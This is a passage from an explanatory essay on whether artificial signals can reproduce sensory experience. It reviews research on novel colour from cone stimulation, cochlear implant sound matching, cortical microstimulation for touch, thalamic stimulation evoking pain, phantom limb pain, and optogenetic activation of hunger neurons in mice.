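The colour therefore depended on the pattern of activity in the cones, however that pattern was produced. The same laser light looked orange or blue-green depending on where it landed, and when the cones were activated in a pattern that no scene can produce, volunteers saw a colour, olo, that no scene has. They described it as "teal", "green" or "green, a little blue", but found its saturation unprecedented. They rated its saturation 4, the maximum, against an average of 2.9 for the single-wavelength lights closest to it in hue.

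Oz also shows how much work a closed loop requires even at a tiny scale. The eye drifts even when someone stares, and if the system gave every cone a constant signal, the colour would fade to nothing within ten seconds. To show a plain square, the system had to follow the drift and switch cones on and off about a thousand times a second as they crossed the square's edges. The square was less than one degree across, about the width of two full moons side by side. Fong and colleagues estimate that a square of two degrees, with the volunteer free to look around it, would take 40,000 cones and ten million doses of light a second.

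### What a cochlear implant sounds like

Unlike Oz, a cochlear implant stimulates the nerve directly. It is used in people whose inner ear no longer turns sound into nerve impulses but whose auditory nerve is intact. The cochlea, part of the inner ear, is a coiled tube in which high notes excite nerve fibres near the entrance and low notes excite fibres further in. The implant's processor splits sound into frequency bands, and a row of electrodes inside the coil delivers the signal for each band at roughly the right depth.

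Most implants have between 12 and 22 electrodes to stimulate the auditory nerve's 30,000 or so fibres. The current also spreads through the fluid in the coil, so neighbouring electrodes excite many of the same fibres. According to *A digital audio workstation approach for matching the sound quality of speech* (Dennison, Berg and colleagues, 2026), implant users distinguish frequencies about ten times less finely than people with normal hearing. Most can still follow speech.

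Researchers had difficulty establishing what speech sounds like through a cochlear implant when every user was deaf in both ears, because users could compare the implant only with their memory of hearing. Surgeons now also implant people who are deaf in one ear, and these people can compare the implant directly with their good ear. Since 2017 Michael Dorman and his colleagues have played a sentence to the implant, played an altered version to the good ear, and changed the alterations until the person said the two sounded alike.

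The first result was that the standard simulations sounded little like the implants. Researchers had long imitated implants with vocoders, which reduce speech to a few bands of noise or pure tones. Implant users rated the noise version 1.7 and the tone version 2.9 on a scale where 10 is a perfect match. Dorman's group then started from natural speech and altered its pitch, resonances and sharpness, and the average rating rose to 8.7. Users of short electrode rows often chose a higher, cartoonish voice, presumably because a short row doesn't reach the part of the cochlea that serves low notes, so the signal for a low note excites fibres that normally carry a higher one.

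Dennison and Dorman's team, which included staff of the implant maker MED-EL, extended the method to music. They tested eleven adults with MED-EL implants, adjusting each sound with ordinary music-production software. Speech matches averaged 9.3. Music matches averaged 6.7 and ranged from 9.5 down to 0, the score for one man because the team couldn't imitate the music as he heard it at all. Some participants heard melodies as a monotone. The ratings may be slightly generous, because the participants and the experimenter worked face to face, each trying to please the other.

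A high match means that a normal ear can hear the same sound as the implanted ear if someone distorts the recording in the right way. For speech, then, hearing through the artificial signal is quite close to hearing a distorted recording with a normal ear. This supports input substitution, since the oddness seems to come from what the signal leaves out and not from its being electrical. The music scores are harder to interpret. Either the software lacked the right distortion, or electrical stimulation can produce sounds that no vibration of the air would produce, which Dennison and colleagues consider possible.

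Implant users also describe the sound differently over time. When Dorman's group asked them about it, many chose words such as "metallic" and "computer-like" for the early days, but about two-thirds called it "clear" after years of use. It is hard to tell whether the sound changed or the users got used to it. If it changed, the same signal produced a different experience once the brain had adapted, and a vat's builders would have to allow for that.

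### Touch that begins in the cortex

Signals about touch reach a strip of cortex that runs down each side of the brain, where neighbouring patches of neurons respond to neighbouring patches of skin. Surgeons working with teams in Pittsburgh and Chicago have implanted electrodes in the hand area of this strip in people with spinal cord injuries. Each person has two arrays, each about the size of a lentil with 32 usable electrodes. A pulse of current through an electrode bypasses the skin, the nerve, the spinal cord and the thalamus, and the person usually feels something in the hand.

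Greenspon, Shelchkova and colleagues (2023), in *Tessellation of artificial touch via microstimulation of human somatosensory cortex*, tested whether the feeling produced by each electrode stays in the same place over time. They stimulated one electrode at a time for a second, and each of three men drew on a picture of a hand where he had felt it. They repeated this for two years in two of the men and seven in the third. The centre of a single day's drawing lay on average 3.5 to 8.7 mm from the long-run centre, depending on the man. Two of the men also drew the same sensations several times in one day, and those drawings varied as much as the ones made years apart, so it is likely that the scatter came from the drawing and that the feeling hardly moved. However, these figures leave out the least consistent electrodes, which made up about a quarter of the total in two men and 60% in the third.

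Two of the men still had some feeling in their hands, so the researchers could touch the skin and record which electrodes picked up a response. When the researchers stimulated an electrode, the men mostly felt the artificial touch within the patch of skin that the neurons around that electrode responded to. For touch, at least, a signal that starts in the cortex is enough to make a person feel something in the hand.

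In 2026 the same teams published *Long-term safety and efficacy of intracortical microstimulation in humans*, which covers five people over periods of two to ten years. The electrodes still produced sensations of touch in the person who had had them for ten years. The weakest current that people could feel rose by an average of 3.67 millionths of an ampere a year, so a fixed current would gradually have felt fainter. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, a review from the same year, reports 53 occasions when a sensation continued after the current had stopped, usually for less than ten seconds but once for about nine and a half minutes. This happened in roughly one in every 23,000 trials and was never painful. The experience therefore doesn't always end with the signal, presumably because the current had set off activity that the brain then kept up by itself.

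A single electrode gives a poor sort of touch. Greenspon, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *Evoking stable and precise tactile sensations via multi-electrode intracortical microstimulation*, found that the feeling was typically weak and hard to place quickly, but that it became stronger and clearer when they stimulated several electrodes whose patches of skin overlapped. Valle, Alamari and colleagues, in *Tactile edges and motion via patterned microstimulation of the human cortex*, a study that *Science* published in January 2025, went on to build shapes. They chose three electrodes whose patches lay in a line and stimulated them together. Their two participants, who didn't know the purpose of the experiment, said that they felt an edge. The preprint gives these scores:

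| What the participant had to identify | First participant | Second participant | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge along the finger, edge across it, or no alignment | 85% | 65% | 33% |
| Shape on the index finger | 82% | 50% | 20% and 33% |
| Direction of movement, out of four | 76% | 78% | 25% |
| Pen, can or ball in the hand | 79% | – | 33% |
| Letter traced on the finger | 48% | – | 20% |

To produce movement, the researchers stimulated neighbouring electrodes one after another, for half a second each. One participant said it was like rolling a finger on a surface. If the bursts overlapped, the participants felt one event in two places, and if more than half a second separated the bursts, they felt two taps. They felt movement only between these limits, which closely match those for real taps on the skin. They compared the speeds of two artificial movements about as well as people compare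 the speeds of real ones. The cortex seems to process the artificial signals by the same rules as real touch.

The evidence comes from very few people, and the first participant did much better than the second on edges and shapes. Greenspon and colleagues report that he had nearly normal sensation in his fingertips, so he is a poor stand-in for someone with no hand. Identifying a pen among three options is also much easier than feeling a pen. The participant received no signals about how far his fingers were open, and Valle and colleagues point out that he could have imagined them wide apart for the can and close together for the pen.

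### Why artificial touch feels odd

People with these electrodes describe some sensations as touch or pressure and others as tingling or buzzing, depending on the electrode. This is probably because of how current excites neurons. In this part of the cortex, one neuron may respond to an edge lying along the finger, its neighbour to an edge lying across it, and a third to something sliding towards the palm. A real object excites some of these neurons more than others, and they fire at slightly different moments. A pulse of current makes all the neurons near the electrode's tip fire together, then briefly suppresses them. No object could do this, so the brain receives a pattern it has never received before.

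Vision has the same problem. The visual cortex contains neurons that respond to lines at particular angles, but when an electric current is applied there, the person usually sees a plain white flash.

Researchers can't yet control each neuron, but they can copy the broad outline of natural activity. When something presses on the skin, the cortex responds strongly at contact and again at release, and only weakly in between. Hobbs, Greenspon and colleagues (2025) tested whether copying this pattern makes the feeling more natural in *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation*. A machine pressed on the base of a participant's thumb for a second. He then received two bursts of current in random order and said which felt more like the press. In one, the current rose and fell with the depth of the press. The other imitated the cortex,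 with strong current for the first and last fifth of a second and half as much in between. The researchers matched the two for strength beforehand and didn't tell the participants what they were comparing.

The result was modest with single electrodes. Three men tested 28 electrodes and favoured the natural pattern on nine, the simple one on three, and neither on sixteen. Two of the men then tried groups of four electrodes. All four were active at contact and release, only one was active in between, and the pulse frequency also changed. The men favoured the natural pattern in 75% of the groups and the simple one in none. In the median group, they chose the natural pattern on about 71% of trials, compared with 59% for the median single electrode.

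A participant who chose the closer of two sensations could still have found both strange. One man said that his choice "felt more focal like an actual poke" and was less warm, which suggests that he was still comparing approximations. The experiment also changed several things between the single electrodes and the groups, so nobody knows which change helped. But people said more often that a sensation felt natural when the activity was closer to natural activity, as input substitution predicts. It would count against the claim if sensations stopped feeling more natural while the activity kept getting closer to natural, but the experiments are too crude to show whether this happens.

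*Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*, also from 2025, took the opposite approach and let three paralysed men tune the current themselves until the sensation suited an object on a screen. They later matched the sensations to the objects better than chance without seeing anything, and they confused objects that would feel alike. But what they saw while tuning also contributed to the experience, so some of the richness they reported may have come from sight.

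### What the subjects already had

Everyone in these studies had a living body and was already conscious when the signal arrived, so the results can't resolve Thompson and Cosmelli's objection that such experiments take consciousness for granted.

Most of the subjects had also had years of normal sensation. The men in Hobbs's study received their implants between 10 and 35 years after injuring their spinal cords. Before their injuries, their hands had presumably trained the neurons that the electrodes now excite. The artificial signals might therefore only revive memories of real sensations. Olo is evidence against a simple version of this idea, because none of the volunteers had seen that colour before. But they had eyes, real light had shaped their visual systems since birth, and the new colour was an extension of ones they knew.

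People who have lost a hand feel touch in a specific part of the missing hand, such as a fingertip, when researchers stimulate the nerves that used to serve that hand. They still have the rest of their bodies, though, and their brains once had a hand to use.

Children who are born deaf and receive cochlear implants early are the best example of people gaining a sense through artificial signals without having had it before. Many of them learn to understand speech and to speak, although almost everything they have ever heard has come through a couple of dozen electrodes at most. What they hear may differ from what other children hear, and they have no normal hearing to compare it with. They also affect the signal they receive from the start, because the microphone picks up their own babbling and the implant feeds it back to them in a closed loop.

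## Pain produced without an injury

Electrodes in the cortex can produce touch that feels faint or odd, but people don't mind it. Pain is harder to imitate because the signals must reproduce its unpleasantness as well as the sensation. Someone who felt the heat of a burn in their hand without minding it would not be having the same experience as a person who touches a hot pan. Brain surgeons have learned something about both the sensation and the unpleasantness in the course of other work.

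Surgeons who treat severe tremor or chronic pain sometimes destroy a small part of the thalamus or implant a stimulating electrode in it. To find the right spot, they lower a fine electrode into the brain of an awake patient, pass currents of a few millionths of an ampere, and ask what the patient feels. Patients usually feel a painless tingling when the current is in the nucleus that relays touch from the skin to the cortex, but they sometimes feel pain when it is just behind and below that nucleus.

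### Pains that patients recognised

*The sensation of angina can be evoked by stimulation* (Lenz et al., 1994) describes a patient who needed an electrode for pain from inflammation around the spinal cord. The patient also had a history of unstable angina, chest pain that occurs when the heart muscle runs short of blood, and a current in this part of the thalamus caused the sensation of angina. Lenz and colleagues later operated on a man with tremor who also had panic disorder. Stimulation behind the nucleus gave him chest pain, and his questionnaire answers showed that it was almost identical to the pain of his panic attacks, including its emotional force.

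*Visceral pain evoked by thalamic microstimulation in humans* (Davis et al., 1995) describes two more cases. One patient, having surgery for tremor, felt pain that was "deep, internal, in a straight line like my appendix pain years ago". The other, who had pain down one side of the body after a stroke, felt pain in the groin and at one stimulation site said it was "like having a baby".

When Lenz's team looked beyond these four people to their other patients, they found that a current caused pain with a strong emotional side only in people who had already had pain of that sort. The rest could feel pain from the electrode, but it did not distress them in the same way.

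Ledoux, Lenz and colleagues (1997), in *The sensory-limbic model of pain memory*, proposed that severe pain changes structures in the limbic system, which is involved in emotion and memory, and that a current in the thalamus can later activate those structures and reproduce the pain. The region behind the nucleus connects to the limbic system through the insula and the secondary somatosensory cortex, a small touch area in the fold of cortex above the insula. On this model, the current would not produce such pain in a patient who had never had it, because the limbic structures would not have been changed.

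A simpler explanation is also consistent with the reports. The electrode might have produced only a tightness in the chest, which distressed the patient because it was familiar from earlier angina. On either explanation, a current led to full-blown pain while nothing new was happening to the body, but on the second, the artificial signal accounts for less of the experience.

### Where the signal has to enter

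Electrical stimulation of the cortex hardly ever causes pain, even though the cortex receives signals from the thalamus. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, Mazzola and colleagues (2012) analysed 4,160 stimulations in 164 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had placed electrodes deep in the brain to find where their seizures began. Only 60 caused pain, or about one in 69. The painful sites were in the back of the insula and the neighbouring secondary somatosensory cortex, and *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain* reports that nobody has described pain from stimulating any other part of the cortex. Stimulating the strip that receives the touch implants is therefore unlikely to produce the feeling of a burn.

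Even in the insula, pain is an unusual response to stimulation. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield got responses from 82 points on it in 36 patients. Most of these responses either involved the stomach or mouth, such as nausea or a strange taste, or were movement, tingling, numbness or warmth elsewhere in the body.

The rate of one in 69 depends on where the doctors put the electrodes, since they were looking for seizures, not pain. It also doesn't show that the rest of the cortex has no part in pain. The cingulate cortex, on the inner face of each hemisphere, is usually active when people are in pain, and damage to its front part can make pain less distressing. Yet *Function of the Human Cingulate Cortex* reports that the body sensations from stimulating it were mainly numbness, electric-shock feelings, cold, heat, itching, pulling and general discomfort. An area may contribute to pain only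 in combination with others, in which case stimulating one spot would leave most of those areas inactive. The unnatural firing that makes artificial touch feel odd may also make pain harder to produce.

The thalamus has an advantage here because a signal that enters there still travels along the brain's own wiring to several areas of cortex at once. *Pain encoding in the human forebrain* (2004) reports on 66 patients and distinguishes two kinds of painful site. At some, the current either hurt or didn't, and making it more intense did not make the pain worse. At others, the sensation was graded. According to *Human Thalamic Somatosensory Nucleus (Ventral Caudal, Vc) as a Locus for Stimulation*, the surgeons tested this with bursts of 4 pulses at increasing speeds, from 10 to 200 pulses a second, then repeated the sequence with bursts of 7, 20, 50 and 100. At one graded site, the patient's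 description changed from tightening to tingling, then warmth, and finally painful heat.

The patient felt heat in a particular part of the body, although nothing warm had touched it and the skin, nerve and spinal cord had played no part in producing the sensation. This is probably the closest anyone has come to reproducing the experience of touching a hot pan without the pan.

Whether a current in the thalamus causes pain still depends on how the cortex responds. When a drug brings on angina in people with heart disease, parts of the thalamus stay active for several minutes after the pain has stopped, while the cortex doesn't. So activity in the thalamus alone is evidently not enough to cause pain.

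An artificial signal can also enter the nervous system much further from the brain. *Pseudoanginal chest pain associated with vagal nerve stimulation* describes a patient with no heart trouble whose implanted stimulator, which sends pulses along the vagus nerve in the neck, caused pain like angina. Angina pain is thought to travel mainly through the spinal nerves, so this single case suggests that pain can convincingly seem to come from an organ without arriving by the usual route.

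The cut nerves and the thalamus are better places to feed pain signals into a brain in a vat than the cortex is, because nobody knows which pattern of activity in which cortical areas would be enough to produce pain.

### Feeling pain without minding it

People can feel pain without finding it unpleasant. Patients with a rare condition called pain asymbolia can tell that something painful is happening to them, and can often say where, but it doesn't bother them. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* quotes a classic description by Schilder and Stengel of a woman who hardly reacted when they pricked her, pinched her or struck her with hard objects. She never pulled her arm back with any force or tried to avoid the examiner. In the 1980s, Berthier and colleagues examined six stroke patients who also failed to withdraw from painful stimuli, or reacted inappropriately.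 These patients didn't react to threatening gestures either, and seemed unable to learn to protect themselves, although their basic senses were intact.

The usual explanation of asymbolia was that damage to the insula had disconnected the areas that register pain from the limbic system. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* casts some doubt on this. It points out that the strokes in Berthier's patients often extended beyond the insula and that nobody has replicated the finding. The patient it describes has lost most of the insula, the front of the cingulate cortex and the amygdala on both sides, yet still finds pain distressing. So researchers don't know which damage causes asymbolia. Doctors have described only about thirty cases, but the condition shows that someone can feel a pain and not care about it.

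Conversely, the opioid fentanyl made pain less intense but no less unpleasant in volunteers who received electric shocks to the pulp of a tooth. Intensity and unpleasantness can therefore vary separately in healthy people as well, so an artificial signal could get one right and the other wrong.

Pain produced without an injury usually seems to have the sensory side of pain but not the emotional side. The 66 patients in *Pain encoding in the human forebrain* described their pain in words people use for things that happen to the skin, and seldom mentioned emotions or feelings from inside the body. The exceptions were the patients with angina and panic attacks, who felt both sides.

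The mildness of the pain in these operations is weak evidence that an artificial burn would have to be mild. The patient knows that the pain comes from an electrode and that the surgeon will switch it off in a moment, and knowing this would make many real pains easier to bear. Part of what makes a burn unpleasant may also come from the body's response, such as a racing heart, which a few seconds of current don't imitate but a vat with a closed loop would.

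### Pain in a limb that is gone

Most people who lose a limb still feel it as a phantom, and many of them feel pain in it without any electrode. *Phantoms and Movements, Or, Are We Really Just Our Brains?* (Meijsing, 2003) describes a man who reached for a cup with his phantom arm and cried out when someone pulled the cup away, because his phantom fingers had just closed on the handle.

Descartes knew of a girl who felt pains in the fingers of a hand that surgeons had removed. He thought the nerves that once ran to her fingers now ended near the elbow, where something was affecting them as an injury to the fingers used to. This is called the bell-rope account. A bell in the butler's pantry rings when someone in the library pulls the rope, but it also rings if someone pulls the rope halfway along.

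One modern explanation is that pain after an amputation can start beside the spine, where the cell bodies of the sensory nerve fibres lie in small clusters called dorsal root ganglia. These cells can start to fire by themselves once the limb is gone. Doctors can test for this with a local anaesthetic, as *Rethinking the causes of pain in herpes zoster and postherpetic neuralgia* explains for shingles. If the impulses start in the ganglion, numbing the nerve further out won't stop the pain, but numbing the ganglion will.

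In 2014, Vaso and colleagues injected 31 amputees with lidocaine around the ganglia, into the fluid around the spinal cord, or both. The phantom pain rapidly disappeared and came back when the drug wore off. The painless phantom feelings disappeared as well. The effect occurred even at doses probably too weak to block impulses from the stump, which points to the ganglia as the source. A source there may also explain why numbing the stump or the main nerve often fails, which *Reaffirming the link between chronic phantom limb pain and maintained missing hand* discusses.

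The rival theory is that after a hand is lost, the neighbouring area of cortex, which serves the face, takes over the hand area, and the resulting confusion causes the pain. For decades the evidence came mainly from comparing amputees with other people. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2025) instead reports scans of three people before a planned arm amputation and for up to five years afterwards. They moved their fingers before surgery and their phantom fingers after it. The pattern of activity was essentially the same, and the lip area had not spread into the hand area. This agrees with *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues, 2016), which found separate maps of the missing fingers in people who had lost an arm decades earlier.

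The sample was only three people, and scans could miss small changes. But a large takeover of the missing hand's area would have been visible, and if it doesn't occur, it can't cause the pain. *Reaffirming the link* also found more activity in that area in amputees with worse phantom pain.

In amputees, an unusually large part of the thalamus responds to touch on the stump. *Phantom sensations generated by thalamic microstimulation* reports that when surgeons put a current into cells that now respond to the stump, some patients feel it in the phantom limb, and the feeling can be painful. Similarly, in one patient whose spinal cord was cut at chest level, cells in the leg's part of the thalamus responded to touch on the chest and belly, but a current there produced a feeling in the leg. Where a person feels a sensation evidently depends on which brain cells are active and where their signals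 go, regardless of which part of the body now activates those cells.

Phantom pain partly supports the idea that a brain without a body could have the same experiences. A person can feel pain in a missing hand, and the brain keeps the ability to produce that pain for decades. If Vaso and colleagues are right, though, the brain also needs signals from the damaged nerves, and the pain stops when those signals stop. In effect, the damaged nerves accidentally supply substitute input. A brain in a vat without those nerves might have no phantom pain until someone replaced the signals.

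### A pain pathway in a dish

Biologists have recently built part of the route that pain signals take. They grow human stem cells into organoids, small clumps of tissue that each resemble a region of the nervous system, and then fuse several together, and neurons from one clump grow connections into the next. *Novel advanced patient-derived in vitro models of pediatric movement disorders* calls the result an assembloid. In 2025, Kim and colleagues described in *Nature* an assembloid of about four million cells, with four parts in a row that represented the sensory neurons beside the spine, the spinal cord, the thalamus and the cortex.

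Chemicals that excite pain-sensing neurons, such as capsaicin, produced a coordinated response along the chain. The researchers also altered the gene for Nav1.7, a sodium channel that pain-sensing neurons need to fire. People who lack this channel cannot feel pain, and in assembloids without it the parts no longer fired in step. A different mutation, which causes attacks of extreme pain in people, made the parts fire together too much.

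Drug developers can use the assembloid to study human pain signalling, but the same early signals can occur in a person who feels nothing. When a surgeon cuts an anaesthetised patient, pain-sensing neurons fire and impulses still travel up the spinal cord. People with a certain faulty gene cannot feel pain, which shows that the signal is necessary for pain, and the assembloid reproduces the fault's effect on the signal. Neither finding is evidence that the signal is enough. The assembloid's cortical tissue has none of the large-scale organisation of a brain, and the assembloid lacks the insula and the limbic structures that seem to make pain unpleasant. Even if it registered anything, there would be no reason to think it found this unpleasant. Experiments on larger pieces of brain address more directly whether isolated brain tissue could be conscious at all.

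### Old pains and new ones

Because some patients recognised their pain, the current might seem to have played back a recording. Phantom limb pain can give the same impression. Before her amputation, one woman had arthritic pain in her fingers in damp weather. Afterwards, the pain returned in her phantom fingers whenever the air became humid.

Surgeons have known since the late 1930s that applying a current to the brain can occasionally cause what a patient describes as a flashback. In *Brain stimulation and elicited memories*, Sjöberg (2022) argues that the current may cause a new mental event that the patient mistakes for a memory, and that the conversation with the surgeon may encourage the mistake. The patient who mentioned an appendix might have been remembering that pain, but might equally have been looking for the closest comparison for an unfamiliar one.

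Remembering pain also produces a weaker effect than the electrodes did. In *An fMRI Study Exploring the Overlap and Differences between Neural Representations*, healthy volunteers felt painful heat and later recalled it. Recall activated many of the same areas, but less strongly, and the back of the insula on the side opposite the stimulus responded only to the real heat. This is one of the few places in the cortex where electrical stimulation can cause pain, so stimulating it appears to supply the activity that is missing when pain is only remembered.

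The effect of electrical stimulation depends partly on the brain's history. *Reorganization of sensory modalities evoked by microstimulation* (1998) compared patients who had chronic pain from nerve injuries with patients who had movement disorders and no such pain. In the first group, more sites in the thalamus produced pain and fewer produced warmth or cold. The total of painful, warm and cold sites was the same in both groups, which suggests that sites that would once have produced warmth or cold had come to produce pain. *Cross modal plasticity in the human thalamus* (2009) covers 487 stimulations in 51 people. In patients with nerve pain, 95% of the responses to stimulation in the middle part of the thalamus were bodily sensations. In patients with psychiatric disorders, 54% of the responses were emotional, and in those with Parkinson's disease, 47% were movements.

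None of this contradicts input substitution, which compares natural and artificial signals sent to the same brain. A brain altered by chronic pain may well turn a natural signal of warmth into pain too. But because brains differ in this way, a signal copied from one person could hurt another person more, or not at all.

It is less clear whether a current can create a pain that the person has never had. A current can certainly produce heat, tightness and pain in places where the patient has no illness, and nothing suggests that each of these sensations repeats a particular earlier event. But every adult has felt a burn and a cramp, so the sensations may still be familiar ones. A pain that was both unfamiliar and distressing would be better evidence, but in the operations by Lenz's team, patients were distressed only by familiar kinds of pain.

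Some people born without a limb have phantoms of it, which suggests that a brain can produce feelings in a body part it has never received signals from. Meijsing describes four such adults, three of whom first felt their phantoms in adulthood, and an eleven-year-old girl, born without forearms or hands, who did sums on her phantom fingers. *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation* (Wesselink, van den Heiligenberg and colleagues, 2019) reports that people born with one hand who had no phantom had a much weaker brain map of the missing hand than amputees did. Congenital phantoms are evidently not the rule, and those in Meijsing's cases are mostly feelings of position and movement. Her cases make it more plausible that a brain could produce a new bodily feeling, but they don't show that it could produce a new pain.

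Studying people born without working Nav1.7 channels could settle whether pain from brain stimulation is only a memory of earlier pain. Their skin and nerves have never sent them a normal pain signal, but their brains are largely intact. If an electric current in the thalamus hurt one of them, the pain could not be a memory. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would be hard to justify the surgery for someone who didn't need it.

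## Hunger produced without an empty stomach

Pain can start with impulses in a nerve, so a device that imitated only nerve impulses might well produce it. The device would probably fail to produce hunger, which also depends on hormones and nutrients in the blood and on the sight of food. But researchers can make a well-fed mouse eat as if it were starving by switching on a few hundred cells in its brain, and several teams have tested how closely the result resembles hunger.

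### A man without a stomach

Early physiologists thought that contractions of the empty stomach were an essential part of hunger. *Hunger Sensations in a Patient After Total Gastrectomy* (Wangensteen and Carlson, 1931) describes a man whose stomach had been removed in cancer surgery. Wangensteen had joined the man's gullet to his small intestine and cut both vagus nerves. Ten months later, the man insisted that his hunger was "just the same" as before, except that it came more often, which he attributed to eating smaller meals. A few crackers or some milk relieved it.

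The man then swallowed a small balloon on a tube, which recorded contractions in his intestine. After eight hours without food he was very hungry, but the intestine was almost still. Another time, when he had eaten only a light breakfast in 32 hours, the balloon picked up weak, regular contractions that nearly stopped after half an hour. He was hungry both before and after this.

The patient described hunger as emptiness in the stomach followed by general weakness. If his hunger really was just the same after the operation, he felt emptiness in a stomach he no longer had, much as an amputee feels a phantom hand.

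This is one man, and he couldn't recall ever having hunger pangs, so losing his stomach may have affected his hunger less than it would other people's. When surgeons later cut the vagus nerves of patients who kept their stomachs, most noticed no change in their hunger. But in one small group, the only patient who could recognise his stomach's hunger contractions had not felt hungry in the two weeks since his operation. The stomach may well contribute to hunger in people who notice its contractions. The man without a stomach still had spinal nerves from his gut, and his blood still carried hormones and glucose to his brain.

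### Hunger in the blood

Much of the research on those blood-borne signals concerns AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus named after the agouti-related protein they release. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* lists leptin, ghrelin and low glucose among the signals they respond to. Leptin, which comes from fat cells, makes AgRP neurons less active, while ghrelin makes them more active. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes the traditional account, in which these hormones change gradually when an animal goes without food, the cells become more active, and the animal wants to eat until a meal restores the hormones to their previous levels.

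In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015) injected mice with ghrelin while recording from AgRP neurons. Activity rose in 81% of the cells and took about 19 minutes to fall halfway back. A substance in the blood can therefore switch these cells on without any nerve impulse from the stomach.

The builders of a vat would have to raise and lower these hormones in step with the signals from a simulated gut. A computer model would need to include the chemistry as well as the wiring. The simulated fly brain described later, for instance, has no hunger state.

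### Switching on the cells directly

Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2011), in *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, stimulated AgRP neurons directly rather than through the blood. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into these neurons in mice, so that pulses of light from an implanted fibre made the cells fire. Within minutes, and without training, the mice were eating voraciously, though the light did not make them drink. Activating only 800 cells was enough, and the mice ate more if the light reached more cells, pulsed faster or stayed on longer.

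*How to control eating behavior--in mice* (2011), an article from the oil chemists' society AOCS, reports that the mice ate about 20 times as much in an hour as control mice did. They ate this much even in the morning, when mice usually rest, and stopped as soon as the light went off.

However, the effect can outlast the light. *Hunger neurons drive feeding* found that mice ate heavily after the light was off if the cells had been active for a while before food was available. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* reports that this drive takes about four minutes to build up and about 47 minutes to fade. Aponte's mice may have stopped eating promptly because they had already eaten for an hour.

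The light imitates natural activity only crudely. Most experiments use 20 pulses a second, but AgRP neurons naturally fire about 1.4 times a second in the morning and 7.6 in the afternoon, according to the reviewers of *Hunger neurons drive feeding*. The light also makes the cells fire together, as electrodes do in the touch cortex.

Mice that are hungry when they get to know a place eat more there later. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* reports that activating AgRP neurons with a drug during this training did not have the same effect, possibly because the neurons have to fire and fall quiet at particular moments.

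### Whether mice dislike it

People usually find hunger unpleasant, and Betley's team tested whether mice dislike having active AgRP neurons. They put each mouse in a two-sided box and turned the light on whenever it entered one side. Twelve mice had light-sensitive AgRP neurons and twelve did not, and each had seven 15-minute sessions. The mice with light-sensitive neurons gradually came to avoid the side with the light, more so in the second half of each session, as one would expect if the hunger takes a few minutes to build up. They still avoided that side in a later test with no light. Hungry mice also came to prefer a place where the researchers had silenced these neurons, while well-fed mice did not.

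The state can't have been very unpleasant, though. Betley's team tried to teach mice to press a lever or poke their noses into a hole to turn the light off, but the mice never learned, although animals do learn such things to avoid an electric shock. The mice also didn't come to avoid a new taste that the researchers paired with the light, whereas they do avoid a taste paired with nausea.

*Hunger neurons drive feeding* disputes the idea that the signal works by being unpleasant and proposes that it makes food more rewarding. Siemian, Arenivar and colleagues (2021) note in *Hypothalamic control of interoceptive hunger* that mice come to prefer flavours they taste after a period of stimulation, and will turn on the stimulating light themselves if food is within reach. The two findings are compatible, because people enjoy a meal more when they are hungry but don't want to be hungry with nothing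 to eat.

Another of Betley's experiments shows what happens when eating does not reduce the hunger signal. Two groups of eleven mice learned on short rations to press a lever for food pellets. One group stayed on short rations and pressed steadily for 15 sessions. The other group went back to eating as much as they liked and worked for pellets with the light on. At first they pressed as much as the hungry mice, but by the last session they pressed hardly more than they did without the light. Eating had not reduced the activity of the cells, so the pellets presumably brought them no relief. When food was free, they still ate as much as before, so they had not lost interest in eating. A vat that gave its brain a constant hunger signal, whatever the brain ate in its simulated world, would have the same fault.

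### Food that the animal has only seen

In a hungry mouse, AgRP neurons become less active well before a meal can have changed the blood. Betley and colleagues implanted a tiny lens in the brain to watch single cells, which glowed more brightly when active. When the mice received a pellet of chow, activity fell in 106 of 110 cells, starting before they ate. A pellet that a mouse could see but not reach had almost the same effect. A piece of wood reduced activity only until the mouse touched it. If the researchers removed food after a few bites, activity gradually returned almost to its earlier level.

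Some of this is learned. A brief light and sound did not quieten the cells until the researchers had repeatedly followed these cues with liquid food.

*Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* found that after food arrived, the cells still fired more than they do in a fully fed mouse, possibly because the animal's energy reserves were still low. Taste also reduces the cells' activity. According to *Negative feedback control of hunger circuits by the taste of food*, activity dips each time the mouse eats, and when researchers used light to cancel the dips, the mice ate more because they took longer to become full.

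To produce ordinary hunger, a simulator would therefore have to simulate the sight, smell and taste of food accurately, as well as the signals from the stomach. An adult brain has learned what food looks like, so it would expect nutrients after seeing a meal, and the simulator would have to supply the matching signals. Without them, the AgRP neurons would probably become active again, as they did when the food was actually wood.

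Expecting a meal also changes the blood. Litvak, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Insular cortex predictions regulate glucose homeostasis*, found in animal experiments that the insula has a short burst of activity just before a meal. Without that burst, the animals didn't release insulin before eating and handled glucose and fat badly afterward. A vat would therefore have to add insulin before the simulated food arrived.

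### A hunger signal in a full body

In most of these light experiments, the stomach was full and the blood carried the signals of a recent meal. Livneh, Sugden and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of Current and Future Physiological States in Insular Cortex*, looked at how this affected the insula. They first recorded from hundreds of cells in naturally hungry mice. Hunger had its own pattern of activity, which gradually changed to a different one as the mice ate. A cue that food was coming shifted activity towards the second pattern for a few seconds. Thirst also had its own pattern, which changed in the same way when thirsty mice drank.

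The researchers then switched on the AgRP neurons of mice that had eaten their fill. When the food cue appeared, the mice tried to get food again, as hungry mice do. But the ongoing activity in their insula still had the pattern seen in full mice, according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers demonstrate how the brain assesses and predicts physiological states* (2020).

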